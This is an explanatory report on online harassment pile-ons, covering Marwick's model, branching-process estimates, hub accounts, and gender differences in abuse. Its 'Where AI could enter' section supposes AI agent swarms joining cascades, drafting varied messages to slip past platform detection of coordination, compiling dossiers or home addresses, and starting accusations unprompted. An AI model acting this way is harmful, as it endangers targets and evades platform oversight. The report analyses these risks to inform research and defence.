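# AI agents and networked harassment: how pile-ons spread and where they can be stopped

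## What a harassment cascade is and how it grows

A harassment cascade, or pile-on, is an attack on one person that grows because people who see it join in and expose others to it. The person under attack is the target, and each account that joins is a participant, whether a person or a program runs it. Pile-ons mostly start on public social platforms, where strangers can reply to anyone, and often spread to email, blog comments and phone calls. The messages range from sarcasm to death threats.

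In a fairly typical case from 2019, an Asian American musician, whom the communication scholar Alice Marwick calls Elise, posted a Twitter thread criticising a white-owned restaurant that advertised its Chinese food as "clean". The thread went viral. Over several days hundreds of strangers attacked Elise on Twitter, on YouTube, on her blogs and by email, most of them calling her a racist. She told Marwick that she was seriously depressed that week and afterwards mostly stopped posting about racism and politics.

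British public bodies also use the term "pile-on", but in the narrower sense of coordinated abuse. *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025), an announcement from the communications regulator Ofcom, lists coordinated pile-ons among the risks that women and girls face online. SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* summarises the underlying guidance, which describes groups ganging up on a specific woman or group of women with abuse, threats or hate. *Abusive and offensive online communications*, from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes harassment that people coordinate against an individual. Coordination can start a cascade, but a cascade can also grow among people who have never spoken to one another and follow no plan.

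### Pile-ons, one-to-one harassment and mass criticism

In one-to-one harassment, one person harms another through persistence, as a stalker does, whereas each participant in a pile-on may write only once. Marwick argues that most platforms' rules fit pile-ons badly because they follow American harassment law, which assumes one repeat offender. One of her interviewees said that Twitter's staff might recognise fifty insults from one sender as harassment, but that usually one account posts a single hostile quote of the target's words and fifty of its followers then send one insult each.

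The line between a pile-on and ordinary mass criticism is harder to draw. Jhaver, Chan and Bruckman (2018), in *The View from the Other Side*, interviewed 13 members of Kotaku in Action, a Reddit forum for supporters of GamerGate. GamerGate was an online movement around video games that began in 2014, and some of its opponents received rape and death threats. From the interviews the researchers built a grid with two dimensions, how intense the speech is and whether it seems justified:

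| | Seems justified | Seems unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| High intensity | Public shaming | Harassment |
| Low intensity | Criticism | Insult |

Intensity depends on both the wording of each message and the number of messages, so even a mild remark like "you're wrong" becomes intense when enough people repeat it. Classifying a message takes judgment, and much of the dispute over GamerGate was about how to classify particular messages.

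Justification is a poor test for a pile-on, since people who join one usually think the target earned it. It is easier to observe whether the messages attack the person, with insults, threats or demands that an employer fire them, or only criticize what the person said or did. It is also easier to observe whether participants draw in others. A thousand replies objecting to a minister's budget are mass criticism, but they become a pile-on once they mainly target the minister personally and each wave of replies draws the next. Some cases are borderline under any test, such as a private person who gets six hundred polite corrections in an afternoon.

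It is also hard to tell a spontaneous pile-on from an organised one. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that users often end up behaving the same way without coordinating, so a burst of similar messages is weak evidence that somebody planned it.

### Marwick's model

Marwick's 2021 account of why people join pile-ons is still useful. She calls it morally motivated networked harassment and based it on interviews with 28 people who had experienced online harassment and nine trust and safety workers, the platform employees who deal with abuse.

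A harassment cascade begins with an accusation that the target has broken a moral norm, which the target may not share. Large platforms show groups with opposed values each other's posts, so a post that one network admires can offend another. Elise's followers saw her thread as anti-racist, while the people who attacked her saw it as racist. The accusation can also change during the attack. Opponents of the feminist media critic Anita Sarkeesian first accused her of wanting to censor video games, then later circulated a dossier of mostly false material, including fabricated pictures, interviews and posts.

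An amplifier, which is an account or community, then puts the accusation in front of many people. Often the amplifier is a hub, meaning an account with a very large following. A woman whom Marwick calls Adrienne had tweeted about gender diversity in young adult novels, and hardly anyone noticed until an account with around 50,000 followers called the tweet racist. Influencers have turned their followers on researchers in the same way. The amplifier need not be rude. *The sociology of networked harassment*, Carrigan's commentary on Marwick's model, describes how a political scientist's mild quote of somebody's post can collect openly racist replies. Newspapers can also be amplifiers. Carrigan watched papers around the world reproduce a tweet by someone close to him, who then received hundreds of misogynistic and sometimes racist tweets over a couple of weeks.

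The third element is the crowd, which Marwick calls the networked audience. Its members are loosely connected, share a moral outlook with the amplifier, and act individually. They show one another that they hold to the norm by attacking the target. Their attacks often focus on whatever trait makes the target vulnerable, such as gender or religion, even when it has nothing to do with the accusation. Targets tend to respond as Elise did, by saying less in public, which is how the crowd enforces its norm on somebody who never accepted it.

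The evidence is weakest on motive. Marwick tried hard to recruit people who had harassed others but found none, so the claim that participants feel justified rests on interviews with targets and platform staff and on earlier psychology. Jhaver and colleagues' interviews with forum members provide slightly more direct evidence. All the members denied harassing anyone, though some held that a person who misbehaves in public deserves to be called out. Experiments have also tested whether harassment looks more acceptable when the target seems to deserve it. Marwick's 28 interviewees were volunteers, which further limits what her study can show about pile-ons in general. Her model describes one way a pile-on can develop, with good examples, but does not show what share develop that way, and she leaves open whether some have no moral motive.

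### Why mild messages add up

Some participants send threats, but many do something much smaller. Bloom and Jordan (2018), in *Are We All 'Harmless Torturers' Now?*, explain how these small acts add up, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the first version, each of a thousand torturers has one victim wired to a dial and turns it a thousand times, by steps too small to feel. Every victim ends in agony, and every torturer has plainly done something terrible. In the second version, each torturer turns each of the thousand dials once. The victims suffer just as much, yet no torturer has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Bloom and Jordan think likes, reposts and clever remarks work the same way, so that one mocking comment may hurt very little, but several hundred of them with a thousand likes can crush a person.

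Jhaver and colleagues point out that much of the abuse in a cascade travels through private messages, so a sender may not know that hundreds of others have written the same thing. They add that it may be unreasonable to call every sender a harasser, even when harassment has clearly taken place.

Joining a pile-on may make people less likely to see it as excessive. The psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed offensive posts to 3,406 people across seven studies. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, as the number of outraged replies grew, observers thought it more normal to condemn the offender, but they also thought the outrage excessive and felt more sympathy for the offender. The Boston Globe's *How viral outrage can backfire* adds that the sympathy did not appear when people had to write an outraged reply of their own. If this holds outside the laboratory,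 the people taking part in a pile-on are the best placed to stop but the least likely to see a reason to.

A moderator who reviews messages one at a time will find that many of them break no rule, because the harm comes from their combined effect.

### A simple model of growth

How large does the total get? A branching process gives a rough answer. In this kind of model every participant brings in some number of new participants, who bring in others, and so on by generations. Two quantities matter. The joining rate is the share of people who see the attack and then take part in it. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new participants that each participant brings in:

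R = average audience of a participant × joining rate

When R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before and the cascade dies out. Adding up the generations gives first wave × (1 + R + R² + …), which comes to:

total participants = first wave ÷ (1 − R)

When R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade keeps growing until it runs out of people. *Information is not a Virus* (2016), a review of social media studies, states that a message keeps spreading if each person "infects" at least one other.

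Suppose a hub with 2 million followers posts an accusation, and the joining rate is 0.0005, or one person in 2,000. The first wave has 1,000 participants. If each of them has 1,000 followers, R is 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5. The next waves have 500, 250, 125 and so on, and the total is 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2,000 participants.

Some participants in a cascade may be software. A bot is an account that posts automatically, with or without a language model. An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools, such as posting or searching, over many steps with little supervision. An operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs a group of such accounts. If an operator sends in 500 agents whose audiences are like those of the human participants, the first wave rises to 1,500 and the total to 3,000. The extra thousand are the 500 agents and 500 people who joined because of them.

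The operator might instead use agents to make the attack look more popular or more justified, so that more of the people who see it join. If the agents' comments raise the joining rate from 0.0005 to 0.0008, the first wave rises to 1,600, R rises to 0.8, and the total is 1,600 ÷ 0.2 = 8,000, not counting the agents.

| Scenario | First wave | R | Total participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub alone | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
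| Hub and 500 agents with 1,000 followers each | 1,500 | 0.5 | 3,000 |
| Hub, with the joining rate raised to 0.0008 | 1,600 | 0.8 | 8,000 |

All of these numbers are illustrative, not measurements from a real pile-on. Extra accounts add to the total in proportion to their number, so the operator would need 3,000 agents to reach 8,000 participants by adding accounts alone. Raising the joining rate has a more than proportional effect, because it enlarges the first wave and every later generation. A 1% rise in the joining rate produces about 2% more participants at R = 0.5 and about 5% more at R = 0.8. The same effect helps defenders. Cutting the joining rate by a fifth, from 0.0005 to 0.0004, shrinks the hub's cascade by a third, from 2,000 participants to about 1,330.

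### How well the model fits

The branching model fits ordinary retweets reasonably well. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) reconstructed 7,736 retweet cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 cascades of shared web links from 2010. The average number of new retweets per retweet stayed roughly constant over many generations, as the model requires, at 0.46 for the referendum and 0.90 for the links, though the second sample leaned towards large cascades. In the formula above, an R of 0.46 gives a total slightly less than twice the first wave, and an R of 0.90 gives ten times the first wave. Gleeson and colleagues also mention earlier work in which the classical version of the model could not fit reply cascades started by celebrities. This exception matters here because pile-ons consist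 largely of replies and often begin with a famous account.

*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) provides data closer to harassment, from reposts traced on Bluesky between January and April 2026. Three posts used coded language to express hostility to trans people, Muslims and diversity programmes. Between 84% and 93% of their reposts came straight from the original post, compared with 26% for an entertainment post of similar reach. Half of the reposts arrived within 3.7 to 13.7 hours, depending on the post. In the branching model, the first wave's share of the total equals 1 − R, so R would be about 0.07 to 0.16 for the hateful posts and about 0.74 for the entertainment post.

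Taken at face value, this weakens the most dramatic line of the worked example. If participants have 200 followers each instead of 1,000, R starts at 0.1. The same rise in the joining rate then takes the total from about 1,110 to about 1,900, which is less than double, whereas the total quadrupled before. On such a platform, the total depends almost entirely on the first post and how many people the platform shows it to.

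This finding calls for some caution. Huang had to infer who reposted from whom, and credited the original post whenever a user followed no earlier reposter. Someone who found the post in a recommendation feed, perhaps because earlier reposts had raised its ranking, would therefore be counted as reposting directly from the source. Huang interprets the pattern as a sign that feeds spread the hateful posts more than chains of followers did. Three other posts with openly violent or confrontational content spread differently, with 17.6% to 44.2% of reposts coming directly from the source, and many of the people spreading them were objecting to them. All six cases also concern reposts of hateful content about groups, which is related to an attack on one person but not the same.

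The model also simplifies in ways that mostly make its totals too high.

Participants' audiences overlap. Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011), in *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, followed 3,553 stories on Digg, a site where users voted for news links and saw what their friends had voted for. About 63% of users who saw a story through a friend had more than one friend voting for it. If half of each participant's followers have already seen the attack, the useful audience in the example drops from 1,000 to 500, R drops to 0.25, and the total drops from 2,000 to about 1,330.

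Seeing something again may also do little to make people respond. When one friend had voted for a story, 1.3% of Digg users voted for it too, and votes from more friends barely raised that share. When ten friends had voted, a model that treats every exposure as a fresh chance overestimated voting about tenfold. Together, the two effects kept most stories below 0.1% of active users. Whether people respond to an attack as they do to a news link is an open question. It matters because the idea of a pile-on is that seeing others join makes people more likely to join.

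*Do Cascades Recur?* (2016) found that a large first burst of sharing may use up the supply of people likely to share. Later bursts happened in other parts of the network, with little overlap in participants. The like-minded crowds Marwick describes probably run out of new participants in much the same way, and a pile-on that seems finished could start again when another community finds the accusation.

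Finally, new accounts have few followers. If nobody follows the 500 agents in the example, they bring in no one, and the total is 2,500 instead of 3,000. They can still reach people by replying under a post that already has a large audience, but then their main effect is on the joining rate.

### Where AI could enter

The most obvious way AI agents could enlarge a cascade is by adding accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns of swarms of AI-run personas that keep their identities over time, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to the responses they get, and need little human oversight. It expects that one adversary could run thousands of these personas, and that agents will map social networks and win followers inside chosen communities, which would overcome the limited reach of new accounts. The forecast is about political influence operations,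 but the technique isn't specific to politics. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* offers some support for the coordination part, citing evidence that language-model agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real information campaigns without direct human control.

A higher joining rate would matter more, at least where R is already substantial. Agents could supply the early replies that make condemnation look normal. Sawaoka and Monin's results suggest that many critical replies have this effect on observers, but also that they increase sympathy for the target. The researchers measured impressions, not decisions to join, so the net effect on the joining rate could go either way, and the rise to 0.0008 in the worked example remains an assumption.

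The branching model leaves out how many messages each participant sends, which increases when messages are easier to produce. If 2,000 participants write two messages each, the target receives 4,000. If a language model drafts ten for each participant, the target receives 20,000 without anyone new joining. Varied wording also makes coordinated accounts harder to detect, since platforms generally look for suspicious similarity between them.

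Researching a target used to take a crowd some effort. When one forum attacked a writer whom Marwick calls Nicole, its members tried to calculate her working hours and studied a photograph of her conference board to find out how she spent her supporters' money. An agent with a search tool could do much of this in minutes. It could also assemble old posts into a dossier that makes the accusation more persuasive, or find the target's home address.

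Agents could also write and publish accusations with no person choosing the target. That would affect how many cascades start more than how large each one becomes. Most accusations probably reach almost nobody, like the complaint against Adrienne before the large account took it up. If one in a thousand reaches a hub, then ten times as many accusations mean ten times as many pile-ons, even if people are no more willing to join than before.

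## How accounts with large followings start pile-ons

An account with a large following can enlarge a pile-on by showing the accusation to more people, and its backing may also make those who see the accusation more likely to join in. This second effect is much harder to measure than the size of the account's audience, which anyone can look up, and most of the research that tries to measure it studies something other than attacks on one person.

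### Hateful posts by verified users

Maarouf, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media*, compared how hateful and normal tweets spread. They used an existing dataset in which five crowdworkers had judged each tweet and the majority vote decided its label. They removed replies, collected every retweet of the remaining tweets, and inferred who had retweeted from whom using retweet times and follower data.

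The result was 25,219 retweet cascades containing 65,946 retweets. Only 991 began with a hateful post, but these averaged about 22 tweets each, counting the original, compared with about three for the normal ones. At least half of the posts got no retweets, so a few large cascades pull these averages up.

Hateful and normal posts may also differ in who writes them and what they contain. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a regression that included the author's followers, accounts followed, tweeting rate, account age and verified status, as well as the post's length and its use of media, hashtags and mentions of other users. The regression lets each trait matter more, or less, for hateful posts than for normal ones. Leaving out everything except verification, it looks like this:

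log(expected cascade size) = a + b × hateful + c × verified + d × (hateful × verified)

Here "hateful" and "verified" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The study estimated c at 1.588 and d at 1.248. For normal posts, having a verified rather than an unverified author is associated with cascades e^1.588, or about 4.9, times as large. For hateful posts, it is associated with cascades e^(1.588 + 1.248), or about 17, times as large. The study's headline result, that hateful content from verified users has 3.5 times larger cascades, is the ratio of 17 to 4.9. The corresponding ratio for cascade duration is 3.2.

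The 3.5 does not compare a verified user's hateful posts with the same user's normal posts. The study did not pair posts by author, and the model's figure for that comparison would be much higher, because the model also predicts larger cascades for hateful posts by unverified users.

The regression holds follower count fixed, so the result is more about status than audience. Maarouf and colleagues suggest that a high-status author makes hate look socially acceptable, which would raise the joining rate in a pile-on. Their finding on follower count gives less support to the idea of hubs. An extra 811,000 followers (one standard deviation) was associated with a hateful cascade about 35% smaller than the effect on normal posts would predict. Large followings may still have helped hateful posts spread, but they helped normal posts more. Mentioning another user was associated with a similar relative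 reduction, of about 42%, which makes the study harder to apply to pile-ons, where the opening post often tags the target.

Another reason for caution is that these cascades, like Huang's Bluesky data, consist of reposted hate speech. Many pile-ons contain little of that, as when a crowd calls somebody a racist. The researchers had also removed the replies, where much of a pile-on takes place. Verification is also a poor indicator that an account is a hub. At the time, Twitter gave it to accounts of public interest, some with modest followings, and users can now buy it.

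The data are also observational, so a hateful post by a politician might spread because the story was already in the news. The researchers calculated that a hidden factor would need to explain 4% of the remaining variation in cascade lifetime to erase the extra effect of verification on hateful posts. They consider this unlikely because even follower count explains less, but a news event might explain that much. Verified users also wrote only 5.4% of the posts. If their share of the hateful posts was similar, the estimate is based on about 50 cascades.

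### How amplification changes who follows whom

A hub's retweet can also change the network that later posts travel through. When a hub retweets a smaller account, some of the hub's followers who see the post start following that account, and most of them keep following it. Smith, Green and colleagues (2025) call this attention brokerage in *Emergent structures of attention on social media are driven by amplification*.

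The difficulty is that a post may already be going viral when the hub finds it, in which case its author would have gained followers anyway. Smith and colleagues dealt with this by treating people who did not follow the hub as a comparison group:

hub's effect = change in follow rate among the hub's followers − change among everyone else

They applied this to two Twitter accounts. The novelist J.K. Rowling had more than 14 million followers and often retweeted posts critical of transgender rights. Jorts the Cat, a humorous pro-union account, had about 200,000. A quirk in Twitter's data service let the researchers estimate when each new follow happened, and they compared follows in the two weeks before a retweet with those in the two weeks after.

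On the day of the retweet, the hub's followers began following the retweeted account at a significantly higher rate than the comparison group. This held for every type of account studied. The hubs' followers were already somewhat more likely to follow these accounts before the retweet, which weakens the comparison. But for at least one type of account per hub, the difference in trends between the two groups would have to grow to more than four times its earlier maximum to cancel the result.

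After the first spike, some of the accounts that Rowling retweeted gained followers slightly more slowly than normal. Smith and colleagues think some of the people who followed during the spike would otherwise have followed later. Similarly, some of the people who attack after an account with a large following posts an accusation might have found it a few days later anyway.

The study excluded quote-tweets because people often use them to mock the post they quote. It therefore covers accounts that the hub endorsed and doesn't directly measure effects on people a hub criticises. In a pile-on, the accuser is likely to benefit. If a hub retweets an accusation and the accuser gains 5,000 followers, the accuser's next accusation starts with a larger audience, even if the hub doesn't retweet it.

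### Followers who attack without being told to

For *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), Doerfler, Forte and colleagues interviewed 17 academics, journalists and activists who had faced harassment over their research or public work. In one common pattern, an influencer names and criticises somebody, and followers attack in large numbers without any plan or instruction. The influencer often sends no abuse and so avoids a ban, even when the attack was easy to foresee.

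The researchers think many of these followers want praise from the influencer or from one another. A journalist in the study described attackers at the edge of a group who hoped to "curry favor with somebody who's a perceived influencer". This differs a little from Marwick's account, in which participants enforce a moral norm, though a person could easily do both. If followers want praise, a hub might affect the joining rate just by being likely to notice who joins.

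The large accounts that amplified attacks appeared to have different motives. Nine interviewees described amplifiers who seemed to object sincerely to them or their work. All nine had encountered right-leaning amplifiers, and two had also encountered left-leaning ones. Six described amplifiers who seemed to want money, votes or an audience, such as the owner of a "click farm" who sold supplements. People who feel threatened by an investigation can also turn a crowd against the investigator, for instance by falsely presenting a researcher who studies the far right as a sympathiser.

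All of this comes from targets, who had to infer the attackers' motives, though many had studied such groups for years. Doerfler and colleagues found interviewees mostly through contacts and referrals, and more interviewees were liberal than conservative, so the counts can't show how common each motive is or how the amplifiers divide politically.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, calls the same pattern "stochastic harassment" and describes two cases from December 2022 in *The Reality of How Harassment Spreads on Twitter*. In the first, three members of Twitter's Trust & Safety Council, a volunteer advisory group, resigned with a public letter about declining user safety. Mike Cernovich, known for spreading the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, replied that they belonged in jail and linked to a story about child pornography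 on Twitter. The former television journalist Lara Logan accused them of complicity in failures to combat child abuse material and wanted them "held accountable". Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, replied to Logan, agreeing with her. Other users then harassed the three in public replies and private messages. According to ADL, council members had no direct part in the company's decisions.

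The second case began when Project Veritas, a right-wing activist group, released an undercover video of a dean at a Chicago school discussing sex education. ADL describes the video as deceptively edited. Gays Against Groomers, an account with more than 145,000 followers, shared it, as did Libs of TikTok. Logan quoted it too, and her followers called the dean a "predator" and a "groomer". After the school deleted its Twitter account, Gays Against Groomers wrote that "none of us will stop coming after them". That comes fairly close to an instruction, but ADL judged that neither Gays Against Groomers nor Libs of TikTok had broken Twitter's rule on hateful conduct.

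The ADL describes what happened but doesn't give counts of abusive messages before and after each post. Several large accounts also repeated each accusation within a short time, so they might have started a similar pile-on even if Logan had stayed silent.

### Gamergate as a counterexample

A pile-on can start without a famous account. Gamergate began in August 2014 with a blog post by a former boyfriend of the game developer Zoe Quinn. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan turned the post into a story about ethics in games journalism and began organising harassment. Users of other forums, such as Kiwi Farms, have organised attacks in a similar way.

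*Measuring #GamerGate* (Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2017) provides the main measurements from Twitter. Its dataset has 1.6 million tweets from 340,000 users. About a million are a random sample for comparison, and the other 659,000 contained the Gamergate hashtag or one of about 300 hashtags that appeared alongside it.

| | Gamergate users | Random users |
|---|---|---|
| Median account age | 788 days | 522 days |
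| Median number of posts | 48,587 | 9,429 |
| Tweets with negative sentiment | about 25% | about 15% |
| Suspended accounts | 9% | 20% |
| Accounts deleted by their owners | 5% | 13% |

Gamergate users also tended to have more followers, follow more accounts and mention other users more often. They look like experienced, very active people with somewhat larger audiences than usual. A crowd like this could sustain an attack without a hub, because larger audiences raise R.

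The data can't show who drove Gamergate at the start, though. Chatzakou and colleagues collected the tweets between June and August 2016, almost two years after it began, when casual participants had probably left. Both supporters and opponents used the hashtag, so "Gamergate users" includes some people who were arguing against the harassment. The study also compares typical users and does not trace how attacks passed between them, so a few hubs could have had a large effect without changing any figure in the table.

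### Abuse before and after a hub's post

A good test would count abusive messages to one named person before and after a post by an account with a large following, and compare people who follow that account with people who don't. Researchers studying named targets have so far done the before-and-after count better than the comparison between followers and non-followers.

*Gender-based online violence spikes after prominent media attacks*, from the American think tank Brookings, examined three attacks on journalists. The television host Tucker Carlson had criticised Taylor Lorenz and Virginia Heffernan on Fox News, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald had criticised Lorenz on Twitter. The researchers collected tweets mentioning each woman in the days before and after, and found that harmful speech increased sharply after the attacks. This is about as close as the evidence gets to the situation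 Marwick describes, but the increases may include reactions to whatever led Carlson or Greenwald to mention the journalist.

*Tick tock traitor* (Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak, 2026), by researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, used language models to find violent posts about 26 American public figures between October 2021 and September 2025. Violent posts against Barack Obama rose more than 1,000% above their monthly median during the period in 2025 when Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, accused him of having intelligence reports fabricated.

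Other spikes make this weaker evidence for hubs than it sounds. Violent posts against California's governor, Gavin Newsom, rose by 950% during the January 2025 wildfires, and those against Senator Ted Cruz rose by 550% after his own remarks about a school shooting. Prominent people criticised Newsom over the fires too, but the fires alone would have angered many people. The baselines are also small. The researchers classified a 5% sample of the posts they found and identified about 8,500 violent ones, nearly half of them aimed at Donald Trump. That leaves an average of roughly four a month for each of the other targets, so a 1,000% rise might mean going from four posts in the sample to 44.

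Another finding from Doctor and colleagues does suggest that some accounts act as hubs. Of the violent posts on X (formerly Twitter) that mentioned one unnamed public figure's account, 85% were aimed at somebody else. Most were responses to the public figure's own commentary, so the account in effect brought together people who were threatening its owner's opponents.

In the Reuters investigation *These judges ruled against Trump. Then their families came under attack*, Parker, Spector and colleagues (2025) traced abuse beyond social media. After Judge John McConnell ruled against the Trump administration's freeze on grants, the activist Laura Loomer posted a photograph of his daughter and accused him of protecting her education department salary, though she no longer worked there. Musk shared the post with his 219 million followers, and Loomer posted nine more times. McConnell's courthouse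 received more than 600 calls and emails, including death threats and messages taunting the family. Some callers were probably angry about the ruling and would have called anyway, but the taunts about relatives are harder to explain without the posts.

The timing also suggests a link in a British case. In January 2025 Musk criticised Jess Phillips, the minister responsible for safeguarding, over the government's handling of child sexual abuse. *Jess Phillips faced 'deluge of hate' after Elon Musk grooming gangs comments* (Coates, 2025) reported the abuse that followed. A court later jailed a man for an email Phillips received one day after Musk's criticism, according to The Guardian's *Devon man jailed for sending utterly deplorable email to Jess Phillips MP* (2025).

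Studies with stronger designs mostly concern groups. Cao, Lindo and Zhong (2022), in *Can Social Media Rhetoric Incite Hate Incidents?*, found that anti-Asian incidents spiked after Trump's first "Chinese Virus" tweets, and used differences between places to help isolate the tweets' effect. In a randomised trial, by contrast, messages from celebrities reduced hateful posting (*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, 2026). Together, these studies make it quite plausible that prominent people change how their audiences treat others, though neither measures the effect on a single target.

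### Starting a pile-on or joining one

In several of the best-documented cases, smaller accounts posted before the largest one did. Loomer posted a photograph of Judge James Boasberg's daughter 11 days before Musk did, and Musk's post drew 42 million views. Project Veritas published the Chicago video, and other accounts then spread it. BoxingScene reported that during the 2024 Olympics, a post on X on 29 July called the boxer Imane Khelif a "man cheating in the Olympics", which the site describes as untrue, and that similar posts and news articles followed. Rowling and Musk took up the accusation on 1 August. Rowling's first post drew nearly 10 million views, according to PEN America's *Anatomy of a Misinformation Campaign*.

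A hub that joins late can still bring in nearly all of a pile-on's participants. Suppose an attack has reached 40 participants and is dying out when the hub from the earlier worked example repeats the accusation and brings in 2,000 more. About 98% of the participants then joined because of an account that did not start the attack.

How much of the pile-on the hub caused depends on what would have happened without it. If the accusation would otherwise have stayed with those 40 people, the hub caused almost the entire pile-on. If three other hubs were about to repeat it, as seems possible in both of ADL's cases, the pile-on might have been delayed by only an afternoon if one hub had stayed silent. Khelif's case is probably somewhere in between, since the accusation was already spreading through news coverage.

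Accounts with large followings probably cause much of the growth in the pile-ons they take part in, often by amplifying someone else's accusation. There is good evidence that they supply the audience, but weaker evidence that their backing makes each person in it more willing to attack. The number of pile-ons that involve such accounts is unknown. Journalists and campaigners notice the cases with famous accounts in them, and a study of randomly sampled targets might find many more attacks like Gamergate, or small ones that no large account touched.

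## How targeting differs between women and men

### The abuse of Carole Cadwalladr

The British journalist Carole Cadwalladr revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited data from up to 87 million Facebook accounts, and linked the scandal to Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 election. She then faced years of abuse on Twitter. In *Carole Cadwalladr*, Posetti, Maynard and colleagues analysed nearly 2.1 million English-language tweets directed at her between 1 December 2019 and 14 January 2021. Language-processing software classified 10,400 of them, about 0.5%, as clearly abusive.

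The researchers then sorted the abusive tweets by what they attacked. Personal attacks made up 55%, attacks on her credibility as a journalist 40%, and political abuse 5%. They classed two-fifths of the personal attacks, or about 21% of all abuse, as sexist, misogynistic or sexually explicit.

The sexist category is imprecise. It includes "witch" and "hag", but also "dickhead" and "fuck off", which people send to men as well. Variations on "cat lady" appeared 2,921 times, but the category holds only about 2,200 tweets, so either many tweets repeated the phrase or some were coded under other categories. The study shows that much of the abuse used Cadwalladr's gender against her. It does not show that a man with the same stories would have received less abuse, because it has no male journalist for comparison.

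According to Posetti and colleagues, the first Twitter user to call Cadwalladr a "crazy cat lady" was Arron Banks, who founded the pro-Brexit campaign Leave.EU and was a subject of her reporting. Guido Fawkes, a right-wing political blog, amplified this kind of insult. In November 2018 Andrew Neil, then a BBC politics presenter, called her a "mad cat woman" in a tweet. He later deleted it, and the BBC said he recognised it was "inappropriate". Cadwalladr holds Neil largely responsible for the misogynistic abuse that continued afterwards, but the dataset starts a year after his tweet, so it can't be used to measure how much abuse the tweet caused. Leave.EU's communications director, Andy Wigmore, sent 38 of the abusive tweets, more than anyone else, before Twitter suspended his account. The main instigators in the study were therefore campaigners and journalists, not elected politicians, though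 Cadwalladr also complained of "trolling" MPs.

The 10,400 tweets came from 7,744 accounts, or about 1.3 each, and only 155 accounts sent five or more. Platform rules against repeat offenders handle this pattern badly. The senders had fewer followers than other accounts that tweeted at Cadwalladr, so most of them probably exposed few new people to the attack. The abuse peaked two or three times a month, often after she posted something contentious or corrected a small mistake.

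### How an automated filter can undercount

The figure of 10,400 counts only what the researchers call "obvious" abuse. Software that reads text tends to miss insinuation and private jokes, and it can't detect abuse in images. *Maria Ressa* (2021), a companion study by the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) of attacks on the Filipino-American editor, found that abusive memes and manipulated images were common and often escaped detection. Leave.EU similarly posted a doctored video that showed men repeatedly slapping Cadwalladr. This kind of data also excludes private messages.

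*Female YouTube Content Creators in Bangladesh* (2026) therefore recommends treating a low share of negative comments as a lower bound on hostility. That is sensible when a filter rarely flags harmless messages, but many filters do so quite often. Two figures describe the errors. Recall is the share of abusive messages that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged messages that really are abusive. Together they give a corrected count:

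estimated abuse = flagged messages × precision ÷ recall

If a classifier catches a smaller share of the abuse sent to one gender, a comparison between women and men will be wrong even when the researchers treat both in the same way. This happened in the largest comparison covered here, *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse* (Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright, 2024), which used 45.5 million tweets sent to 4,602 British MPs, journalists and footballers between 2021 and 2023. When tested on tweets that people had already labelled, its classifiers caught 65% of the abuse sent to male MPs but 56% of the abuse sent to female MPs. For footballers, they caught 64% for men and 51% for women. For journalists there was hardly any difference.

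| | Abusive share of tweets to men | Abusive share of tweets to women | Men's abuse relative to women's, adjusted | Same ratio, corrected for classifier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPs | 11.4% | 9.4% | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Journalists | 7.3% | 6.8% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Footballers | 2.5% | 0.9% | 2.79 | 1.83 |

The adjusted ratios come from regressions that hold constant how many tweets each person received, how many followers they had and how many of their own posts drew replies. A ratio of 1.26 means male MPs received 26% more abusive tweets than otherwise similar female MPs. The last column applies the formula above to Burke-Moore and colleagues' figures. This correction is rough because it assumes the classifiers made the same kinds of error on 45.5 million tweets as on the few thousand test tweets. The correction removes much of the gap for MPs and footballers, but men still receive more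 abuse in all three professions.

### The UN Women survey

Surveys can reach abuse that tweet counts miss, including private messages and attacks offline. Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping point*, surveyed human rights defenders, activists, journalists and other public communicators for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. The results cover 641 women from 119 countries. (Newsday published a figure of more than 6,900 participants, but the researchers had 1,588 valid responses in total, of which they used 874.)

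The survey ran in five languages between August and November 2025. The researchers sent the questionnaire through the networks of UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and partner organisations, and participants helped to recruit others ("snowballing"), so the sample wasn't random. They defined online violence broadly, to include harassment, threats, surveillance, sexual images and the publication of home addresses. The last three rows of the table below come from a second report on the same survey, also called *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

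| Experience | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Online violence in the course of their work | 70% |
| Offline attacks, abuse or harassment that they linked to online violence | 41% |
| Online violence that they believed involved AI | 24% |
| Unwanted sexual advances by private message | 27% |
| Personal images shared without consent | 12% |
| Deepfakes or other manipulated images | 6% |

The offline attacks range from verbal harassment to stalking and physical assault. The AI figure is harder to interpret because it reflects what women knew or believed about the abuse, and a target usually can't tell whether a language model wrote an insult. Deepfakes and manipulated images are easier to recognise, but only 6% of the women reported them, so most of those who reported AI-assisted abuse must have meant something else. The survey also closed before users made a wave of sexual images with the chatbot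 Grok.

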